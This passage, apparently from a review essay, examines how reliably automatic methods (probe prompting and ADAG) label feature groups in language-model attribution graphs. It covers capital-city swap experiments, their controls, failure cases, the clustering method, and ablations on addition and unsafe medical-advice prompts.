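| Features amplified | States redirected, out of 49 | Individual runs that succeeded | Features per run | Total influence per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 | 30.1% | 96.5 | 0.067 |
| Human groups | 38 | 26.2% | 4.0 | 0.014 |
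| 21 most influential features | 3 | 6.1% | 21 | 0.073 |
| 100 most influential features | 6 | 12.2% | 100 | 0.146 |
| 200 most influential features | 1 | 2.0% | 200 | 0.197 |
| Human features with shuffled labels | 0 | 0% | 3.4 | 0.004 |

The automatic and human groups did about equally well. They differed by only two states, which could easily be chance. Selecting features by influence worked less well than either. Sets of highly influential features rarely produced "Austin", even though they had more total influence than the automatic groups.

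The human groups needed only about four features per run, compared with almost a hundred for the automatic ones. This favours the human labels, because most features in a set of four probably have to be relevant, while a set of a hundred can still work with many mislabelled ones. The labels aren't the only difference, though, because Neuronpedia lists the public annotation under single-layer transcoders and probe prompting used a cross-layer dictionary.

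The success counts for the labelled groups are also higher partly because each state gets several attempts. The method divides the groups into three kinds, for the city, the state and the capital, and tries each kind alone, each pair and all three together. A state counts as redirected if any of these seven variants works. The influence-only sets had no such variants, so the rates for individual runs are a fairer comparison. The automatic groups succeed nearly seven times as often as the best influence-only set when counted by state, but about two and a half times as often when counted by run.

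An earlier run of the experiment gives some idea of how much the variants matter. In that run, the influential features inherited the automatic labels, and the software used those labels to choose seven subsets. The sets of 21, 100 and 200 features redirected 63%, 69% and 82% of the states, compared with 6%, 12% and 2% without the labels. The top 200 did as well as the full automatic groups.

Birardi and Paulo rightly discarded this version as an unfair control. But it also suggests that the names help to select useful subsets from features that don't work when amplified all together. Part of the gain, however, could come from having seven tries with smaller sets. They could separate the two explanations by giving the influence-only condition seven random subsets of the same sizes.

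The shuffled condition comes closest to testing the names. It keeps the 22 features from the human annotation but permutes their group labels, so the seven variants select the wrong features. It never produced "Austin", which suggests that repeated attempts aren't enough without the right labels. However, the features it selected had less than a third as much influence as those in the human condition (0.004 compared with 0.014), which may explain part of the failure. The 49 failures are also not independent if they all came from the same shuffle. A more convincing test would use many shuffles and keep only those with about as much influence as the real groups.

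All these results are for one target, the Dallas graph, because it is the only one in the study with a public human annotation. In every condition, the researchers used automatic labels to choose which features of the source state to suppress, an average of 1,253 per state. The comparison therefore tests only the labels of the amplified features.

### Four kinds of facts

The larger experiment has no human groups but covers more targets. It swaps each entity in a domain for every other one, so the 50 states give 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs. The model has to name a founder in the products domain, such as Mark Zuckerberg for Facebook, and the painter's first name in the paintings domain.

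One control uses random features, with the same number in each layer as the labelled set. The other adds the most influential features, in order, until their total influence matches that of the labelled set. The number of features in this control is

*K* = the smallest *k* for which *I*(1) + *I*(2) + … + *I*(*k*) ≥ *B*

where *I*(1) is the influence of the most influential feature, *I*(2) that of the next, and *B* is the total for the labelled set.

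| Domain | Pairs | Labelled, default settings | Labelled, best variant and strength | Random features | Influence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 2,450 | 31.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 6.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 4.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled groups are clearly ahead in three domains. For paintings, the influence-only control covered only 56 pairs. The labelled groups succeeded on 16.1% of those and the control on 7.1%, a difference that could be chance (*p* = 0.23). The influence-only result for products also seems to come from a smaller set of 90 pairs, and the labelled groups succeeded on 50.0% of those.

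The 0.7% for random features in the US domain can't be right as described. It is supposed to be the success rate for the best of three random sets on each pair, at either the default strength or a tuned one. But single random sets succeeded in 4.6% of runs at the default strength, and choosing the best of several can't lower the rate. This doesn't undermine the main result, because even if the three sets never succeeded on the same pair, they would succeed on only 3 × 4.6% = 13.8% of the pairs at that strength.

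A bigger qualification is that the labelled results depend heavily on choosing the best run, which raises the rate for books from 6.7% to 77.8%. Tuning the strength adds at most 12 percentage points in any domain, so most of the improvement comes from choosing which groups to amplify. The best choice often leaves out features for the entity named in the prompt, because they interfere with the answer. The high rates therefore show that some combination of the labelled groups usually works, but someone who relied on the labels without trying the combinations would do much worse.

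The search for a suitable strength is systematic. Amplifying features too much turns the output into nonsense, so Birardi and Paulo measured how far each swap changed the model's next-token probabilities. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and found that it rises roughly in a straight line with the strength *M*:

*D* = *aM* + *b*

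In 30 test runs, no swap succeeded when *D* was 12 or more. The software therefore estimates the strength at which *D* would reach 12, (12 − *b*) / *a*, and tries 80% of it. For the swap from Texas to Oklahoma, *a* is 0.218 and *b* is 9.34. This puts the limit at about 12.2, so the software next tries a strength of 9.

A response counts as a success even if it gives only part of the answer, such as "Mark" for "Mark Zuckerberg", or if the answer appears later in the output. This loose definition may raise all the success rates, but it also applies to the controls, so it can't easily explain the gap between them and the labelled groups.

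Neither control tests whether a group has the right name rather than a similar one. The random features come from outside all the named groups, so they are probably less relevant to the prompt. Outperforming them shows that the named groups contain something useful. A stricter control would amplify a related but wrong group, such as one named "Texas" when the target answer is "Oklahoma City".

### What the failed swaps reveal

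Some failed swaps are more informative about the labels than the successful ones. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model produced "Kansas is Hutchinson". Hutchinson is a city in Kansas, but the capital is Topeka. Birardi and Paulo conclude that the features in the "Kansas" group encode cities in Kansas and not Topeka specifically. The label names the right state, but it would be wrong to say that the group retrieves the capital. Testing only whether the features fire on text about Kansas would not have shown this.

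However, they can't be sure that the label is the cause. They also use the swap from Vermont to Kansas as an example of another problem, where the signal for the target fades when they reduce the strength. Amplifying features too much can also produce a wrong city. At a strength of 20, swaps to Oklahoma tended to give Tulsa, the city named in the prompt for Oklahoma. At a strength of 5, the answer became Oklahoma City, and 37 of the 42 swaps that had failed now succeeded. For Kansas, none of the four strengths they tried worked, which makes a fault in the label more likely.

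Birardi and Paulo found a similar confusion among products, where features labelled as the company encode the product. A rule that names features after their peak tokens is prone to this mistake because a company and its product often have the same name. For example, a feature that peaks on "Facebook" could represent either the company or the product.

Names of people cause the same problem in the paintings domain. The answer for a Monet is "Claude", which has many meanings unrelated to painting. A feature that peaks on "Claude" in a probe about Monet gets a label that fits the probe, but amplifying the feature can push the model towards a different Claude. Unlike "capital (economics)", which had the wrong sense for its prompt, this label doesn't specify a sense. The paintings domain also had the highest share of error nodes, at 17%, so not every failure there is due to ambiguous names.

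The method failed when Birardi used English probes on the French for "the opposite of 'small' is". The activations were incoherent and the software found no valid groups. The list of function words was also in English, so the software couldn't recognise *est* as the French "is". French probes, a longer list of words to exclude and some manual corrections improved the result, but the method remained unreliable in other languages. An annotator would notice this failure, but mixing languages would be more dangerous if it produced plausible names.

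### Why a successful swap does not verify each label

A swap tests the combined effect of many features. In the products domain, Birardi and Paulo tried to redirect answers to Facebook's founder by amplifying only the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential features from a labelled set of 67. They tried four different strengths and never succeeded. With Alibaba as the source, the top feature alone led to text about "the founder of Alibaba", and only the full set produced "Mark Zuckerberg". The successful swap is good evidence about the 67 features together, but it doesn't confirm the label of any single feature.

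Removing features one at a time wouldn't necessarily show which ones are mislabelled. In an invented example, a group named "Austin" has ten features, and a swap changes the answer if they add at least 12 to the score for "Austin". Eight of them add 2 each, for a total of 16, so the swap succeeds. The other two are mislabelled and add nothing. Removing one of the eight correct features still leaves a total of 14, so the swap succeeds, just as it does when a mislabelled feature is removed. The researchers would have to measure the change in the score, and even then a correctly labelled feature might contribute little because other features have the same effect.

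Checking a feature's label requires testing that individual feature, including on texts that almost fit the label. Birardi planned such controls in the 2025 post, using wrong but plausible capitals. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes agents that run similar tests on sparse autoencoder features. For each proposed explanation, the agents write 24 test texts by default, some that should activate the feature and some that should not, along with edge cases and deliberately misleading texts. They compare their predictions with the feature's actual activations and revise the explanation, aiming by default for 80% accuracy.

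Wider probing can also find responses that nobody thought to look for. *From Input to Output* describes a method that tries candidate tokens in six short templates instead of starting from the concepts in one prompt. For one feature, the programming keyword "endforeach" gave the strongest response in five of the templates and the second strongest in the other. The keyword doesn't appear in any of Neuronpedia's examples for the feature, so a label based on those examples would have missed it.

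Probe prompting already measures every feature on every probe, so near-miss texts would be easy to add. A few sentences about Oklahoma, Houston and the Texas legislature would show which of the six "Texas" features in the public Dallas annotation respond to Texas in particular and which respond to states, cities or government in general.

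## Does labelling features by their role in the graph work better?

Labelling features by their role probably gives better groups, but there is little evidence that it gives the groups more reliable names. The main example is *ADAG*, short for "Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs" (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *ADAG* measures which words in the prompt each feature depends on and which answers it promotes, then groups features that are similar in both respects. A language model then names the groups. In an experiment on unsafe medical advice, removing some groups had the effect their names suggested, but removing others had the opposite effect.

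The experiments use neurons, mostly from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although the method could also work with transcoder features.

### Locality bias

An explainer normally works from the text around the token where a feature fires and the tokens that the feature directly promotes. Arora and colleagues call the assumption that this evidence is enough to explain the feature "locality bias". The evidence would be misleading if the feature depended on a word much earlier in the text or affected one much later.

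To see how common this is, the researchers sampled 128 neurons from each layer, found the texts that activated each one most strongly, and calculated how much each earlier token contributed to the activation. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers, and explained less and less in later ones. For outputs, they looked for the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the next token. In layer 0, this neuron was at an earlier position in the text more than half the time.

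The result for inputs is more worrying because annotators rely on short excerpts throughout the model, whereas they already know that promoted tokens reveal little about features in early layers. Neuronpedia's newer method shows the explainer only 24 tokens around each peak. However, these measurements are for neurons, and transcoder features could be more or less local. The measurements also exclude the marker that opens every text, which receives most of the attribution in later layers.

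### Input attribution and output contribution

In place of excerpts and promoted tokens, ADAG gives each feature an attribution profile with two parts. The input attribution of feature *f* to token *i* of the prompt is

input(*f*, *i*) = *x*(*i*) · ∂*f* / ∂*x*(*i*)

where *x*(*i*) is the vector that represents the token at the start of the model, and the derivative shows how the feature's activation responds to changes in that vector. The output contribution of *f* to a possible next token *j* is

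output(*f*, *j*) = *f* × ∂*y*(*j*) / ∂*f*

where *y*(*j*) is the score the model gives to that token. By default, ADAG calculates this for the five most likely next tokens.

In an invented example, a Texas feature in the Dallas graph has an input attribution of 4 to "Dallas", 1 to "state" and 0 to "capital". Its output contributions are 2 for "Austin", 1 for "Texas" and 0 for "Oklahoma". This profile shows that the feature depends mainly on "Dallas" and pushes the model towards "Austin".

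Output contributions include effects that pass through later layers, which a list of promoted tokens leaves out. But the calculation freezes attention patterns, as attribution graphs usually do, so it misses any effect a feature has by changing where the model attends.

Profiles also avoid labels that fit the corpus but not the prompt. A neuron that fires mainly on "capital" in financial texts would get a profile based on what it does with "capital" in the Dallas question. But the profile covers only the prompts in the study, so a name based on 50 questions about state capitals might not fit the same neuron on other prompts.

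### Grouping before labelling

To compare two features on a prompt, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity of their input profiles, *a*, and of their output profiles, *b*. Cosine similarity is 1 if two profiles are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. ADAG sets negative values to 0 and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

It then averages the result over all the prompts on which both features survived pruning.

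The harmonic mean is low if either similarity is low. For example, a "say Austin" feature and a feature that makes "Austin" less likely might have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of −0.8. The negative similarity counts as 0, so their combined similarity is also 0, which gives ADAG no basis for grouping them. An ordinary average of 0.9 and 0 would be 0.45.

The next step is spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as the strengths of connections in a network and looks for sets of features with strong connections to each other. If *S* is the matrix of similarities and *D* is a diagonal matrix of its row sums, ADAG computes

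*L* = *I* − *D*⁻¹ᐟ² *S* *D*⁻¹ᐟ²

The eigenvectors of *L* with the *k* smallest eigenvalues give each feature *k* coordinates. The standard k-means algorithm then sorts the features into *k* groups by these coordinates.

On the capitals questions, Arora and colleagues used spectral clustering to form 64 groups, and essentially no two neurons in the same group had completely opposite effects on the output. When they applied k-means directly to the profiles, 10.3% of pairs in the same group had completely opposite effects. Spectral clustering also produced groups that were much more even in size. However, the groups were not clearly separated, with a silhouette score of only 0.19, where a score close to 1 indicates distinct groups and a score close to 0 indicates overlapping ones.

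ADAG groups features before labelling them, so a wrong label can't put a feature in the wrong group, as it can with the method of Patel and colleagues. ADAG also uses some information about how attribution flows through the graph, since each feature's profile connects it to the prompt and the output. But it doesn't use the edges between features to form the groups.

This makes it hard to separate consecutive steps. Suppose a Texas feature gets all its input from "Dallas", while a "say Austin" feature gets half from "Dallas" and half from "capital". The cosine similarity of their inputs is 0.71. If their outputs have a similarity of 0.9, the combined figure is 0.79, and ADAG might well put both features in one group even though the first feeds the second.

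### From profiles to names

ADAG averages the profiles of all the features in a group and writes separate descriptions of the inputs and the outputs. To describe the inputs, it gives a version of Llama trained to explain neurons the prompts with the most important tokens marked. To describe the outputs, it gives Claude Haiku 4.5 the possible next tokens with scores from −10 to 10. As in OpenAI's explainer and simulator method, a language model then uses each candidate description to predict the scores, and ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the actual scores.

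Separate descriptions should prevent the confusion between "cities" and "say a city". But Claude Opus 4.6 condenses both descriptions into a name of one to three words, which can bring the confusion back. A group named "Dallas Texas" might respond to those places, promote their names or do both. The names do mark suppression, as in "not[southern capitals]".

*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) points out that ADAG changes the evidence used for grouping but still relies on language models to write and score the labels.

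### Scores on hand-made groups

Arora and colleagues tested the descriptions separately from the clustering by using eight groups that people had made by hand for the Dallas question. An expert and the language models wrote descriptions from the same information, and a simulator scored both. The average scores for inputs were nearly the same, at 0.779 for the expert and 0.774 for the models. For outputs, the models averaged 0.812 and the expert 0.648.

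The models had an important advantage because each of their scores is the best of 20 attempts, while the expert seems to have had only one. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. A standard deviation of 0.09 would be enough to explain the whole difference in output scores, even if a typical description from the model were no better than the expert's. The standard deviation isn't reported, but increasing the number of attempts from 5 to 20 raised the models' input scores substantially.

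The simulator may also favour descriptions written by another language model, as the judge seemed to in Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison.

The models did worst on the "say Austin" group, for both inputs and outputs. The expert's input description for this group scored 0.665 and the model's scored 0.437. The expert also did better on the inputs of the other two "say X" groups.

The study shows that descriptions based on attribution profiles can score about as well as an expert's, or better. It doesn't show that they are more accurate than ordinary descriptions based on activating texts from a corpus, because it doesn't compare the two.

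### Removing groups on the capitals questions

To test the whole system, Arora and colleagues ran ADAG on all 50 capitals questions and set the neurons in one group at a time to zero. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question.

| Group removed | Result on the Dallas question |
|---|---|
| capital city first token | "Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
| Dallas Texas | "Austin" falls to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
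| not[southern capitals] | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

These effects fit the names, and the researchers conclude that the labels are accurate. Of the other 22 groups they tested on this question, only "capital city initiation" changed the probability of "Austin" by more than three percentage points. Removing it cut the probability to 87.9%, which also fits its name. Eleven of the 25 names begin with "not", which suggests that removing those groups should make a correct answer such as "Austin" more likely. The probability rose for five of the eleven, stayed the same for three and fell for three. Almost all of these changes are too small to be much evidence about the names, and the probability of "Austin" could not have risen much.

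The question about Atlanta is a better test because the model was less certain. Llama's usual answer appears to have been "Georgia", which is wrong. Of the groups tested, only "state name bias" changed the top answer to "Atlanta" when removed, as its name suggests. Removing "not[southern capitals]", however, seems to have made "Atlanta" less likely and "Georgia" more likely. The longer description of what seems to be the same group explains why. In that description, the group suppresses the names of states as well as capitals, but the short name mentions only the capitals.

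Some names also vary between appendices. What appears to be the same group is called "not[factual city answers]" in one and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in another. The input descriptions can be worse. One for the Dallas and Texas group mentions "hard drinks", and another begins with the meaningless word "mustacheardownloader".

In the larger model Qwen3 32B, removing a group named "Sacramento S-capitals" cut the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%. Arora and colleagues describe this group as a broad one for capitals, so the name is much too narrow. This may be partly due to the instructions, which call for distinctive names that are as specific as possible.

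The automatic groups also obscure the most interesting part of the Dallas example, the model's step from the city to the state. The hand-made version shows this step with separate groups for Dallas and Texas. In ADAG's results for this question, only one group, "Dallas Texas", names either place, so the step is probably no longer visible.

### Better names for addition

On addition, ADAG found more structure than grouping by descriptions had. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and sorted the neurons into 256 groups. For 18 + 24, one group is "sums near 42", which contributes mainly when the answer is around 40 or 140, and another is active when the answer is even. Earlier research had found that the model adds by combining many such rules of thumb.

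Patel and colleagues, whose group labels hardly ever described a mechanism, used a different model and different units, so the comparison isn't exact. But a likely reason for the difference is that ADAG's explainers can recognise "sums near 42" from behaviour on thousands of sums rather than a few texts.

The interventions give less support to the names. Neither removing nor doubling any single group changed the top answer from 42. This could simply mean that the groups are redundant, but some smaller effects contradict the names. "First operand echo" sounds like it makes the model repeat the first number, 18, but on this sum the group seems to do the opposite. Removing it raised the probability of 18 from its usual 7% or so to 24.4%, and doubling it cut the probability to 0.3%.

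### Do the names predict effects on medical advice?

The medical experiment used a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give unsafe advice about medication. Arora and colleagues ran ADAG on variants of the prompt and obtained 20 groups. They removed or doubled each group on the original prompt, generated 50 answers each time, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether the answers were harmful. Without intervention, it judged 28% of the answers harmful.

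| Group | Harmful answers when removed | Harmful answers when doubled | Does the effect of removal fit the name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% | Yes |
| cautious medication hedging | 54% | 26% | Yes |
| safety refusal trigger | 28% | 66% | No change |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% | No, the opposite |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% | No, the opposite |
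| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% | Unclear |

The last column is an inference from the published results, since the researchers don't systematically compare the names with the effects.

The same comparison can be made for all nine groups whose names refer to safety, caution, refusal or disclaimers. If the names are right, harmful answers should become more common when a group is removed and less common when it is doubled. Removal increased the rate of harmful answers for seven of the nine groups, although two of the increases were only 2 and 6 percentage points. Doubling reduced the rate for only two groups and increased it for the other seven.

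Even the increases after removal are weak evidence for the names, because most interventions increased the rate. Removing a group increased it for 13 of the 20 groups, and doubling a group increased it for 17. With 50 answers per condition, the standard error is about 6 or 7 points for most of these rates, so many of the smaller changes could be chance. The rise to 88% after removing "pills safety redirect" is far too large to be chance. Removing this group also made 21% of the answers incoherent, compared with 5% normally, but that can't account for the rise.

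The mismatches may arise because ADAG traced these prompts from the point just before the answer begins, so the output contributions cover only the answer's first token. If a group promotes "I", the answer could continue with "I can't" or "I would", and the explainer's choice between them is a guess. All three groups with "refusal" in their names contributed more on variants of the prompt that produced more harmful answers, which suggests that some of these guesses were wrong.

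The names can also miss a group's more general role. One group is called "urgent medication reminders" in the table of results and "medical pronouns" in the text, but Arora and colleagues think it serves general instruction-following. An annotator wouldn't expect that from either name, and one who saw harmful answers fall to 0% might conclude that the group specifically encourages bad medical advice.

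Something similar could explain "medication safety deflection". The judge counted an answer as harmful if it suggested taking a pill without proper checks, so an answer that didn't engage with the question would probably count as safe. The answers were all coherent after either group was removed, but that doesn't show whether the model had become more careful or had stopped following the request. Reading the answers would help settle this.

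Across variants of the prompt, "medication safety deflection" contributed more where harmful answers were rarer. This correlation fits the name, and only the intervention suggested the opposite effect.

### What people still decide

People still choose the prompts, the pruning threshold and the number of groups in ADAG, which Arora and colleagues call fully automated. Arora and colleagues used 64 groups for capitals, 20 for medical advice and 256 for addition, but they give no rule for choosing these numbers. In the earlier study that developed the tracing method, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the researchers also excluded 12 neurons by hand.

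The number of groups matters more for ADAG than for a human annotator, because ADAG has to put every neuron that remains after pruning into a group. With too few groups, neurons with different roles end up together, and with too many, one role is split between several names. A simple check would be to run the clustering with different numbers of groups and trust only the groups that keep roughly the same members.

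The choice of prompts can determine which roles ADAG can distinguish. Dallas seems to be the only Texan city in the 50 capitals questions, so neurons for Dallas and neurons for Texas are hard to tell apart because both depend on the word "Dallas" and favour "Austin". Adding questions about Houston and San Antonio should help, because the Texas neurons would contribute to the answers for all three cities and the Dallas neurons only to the answer for Dallas.
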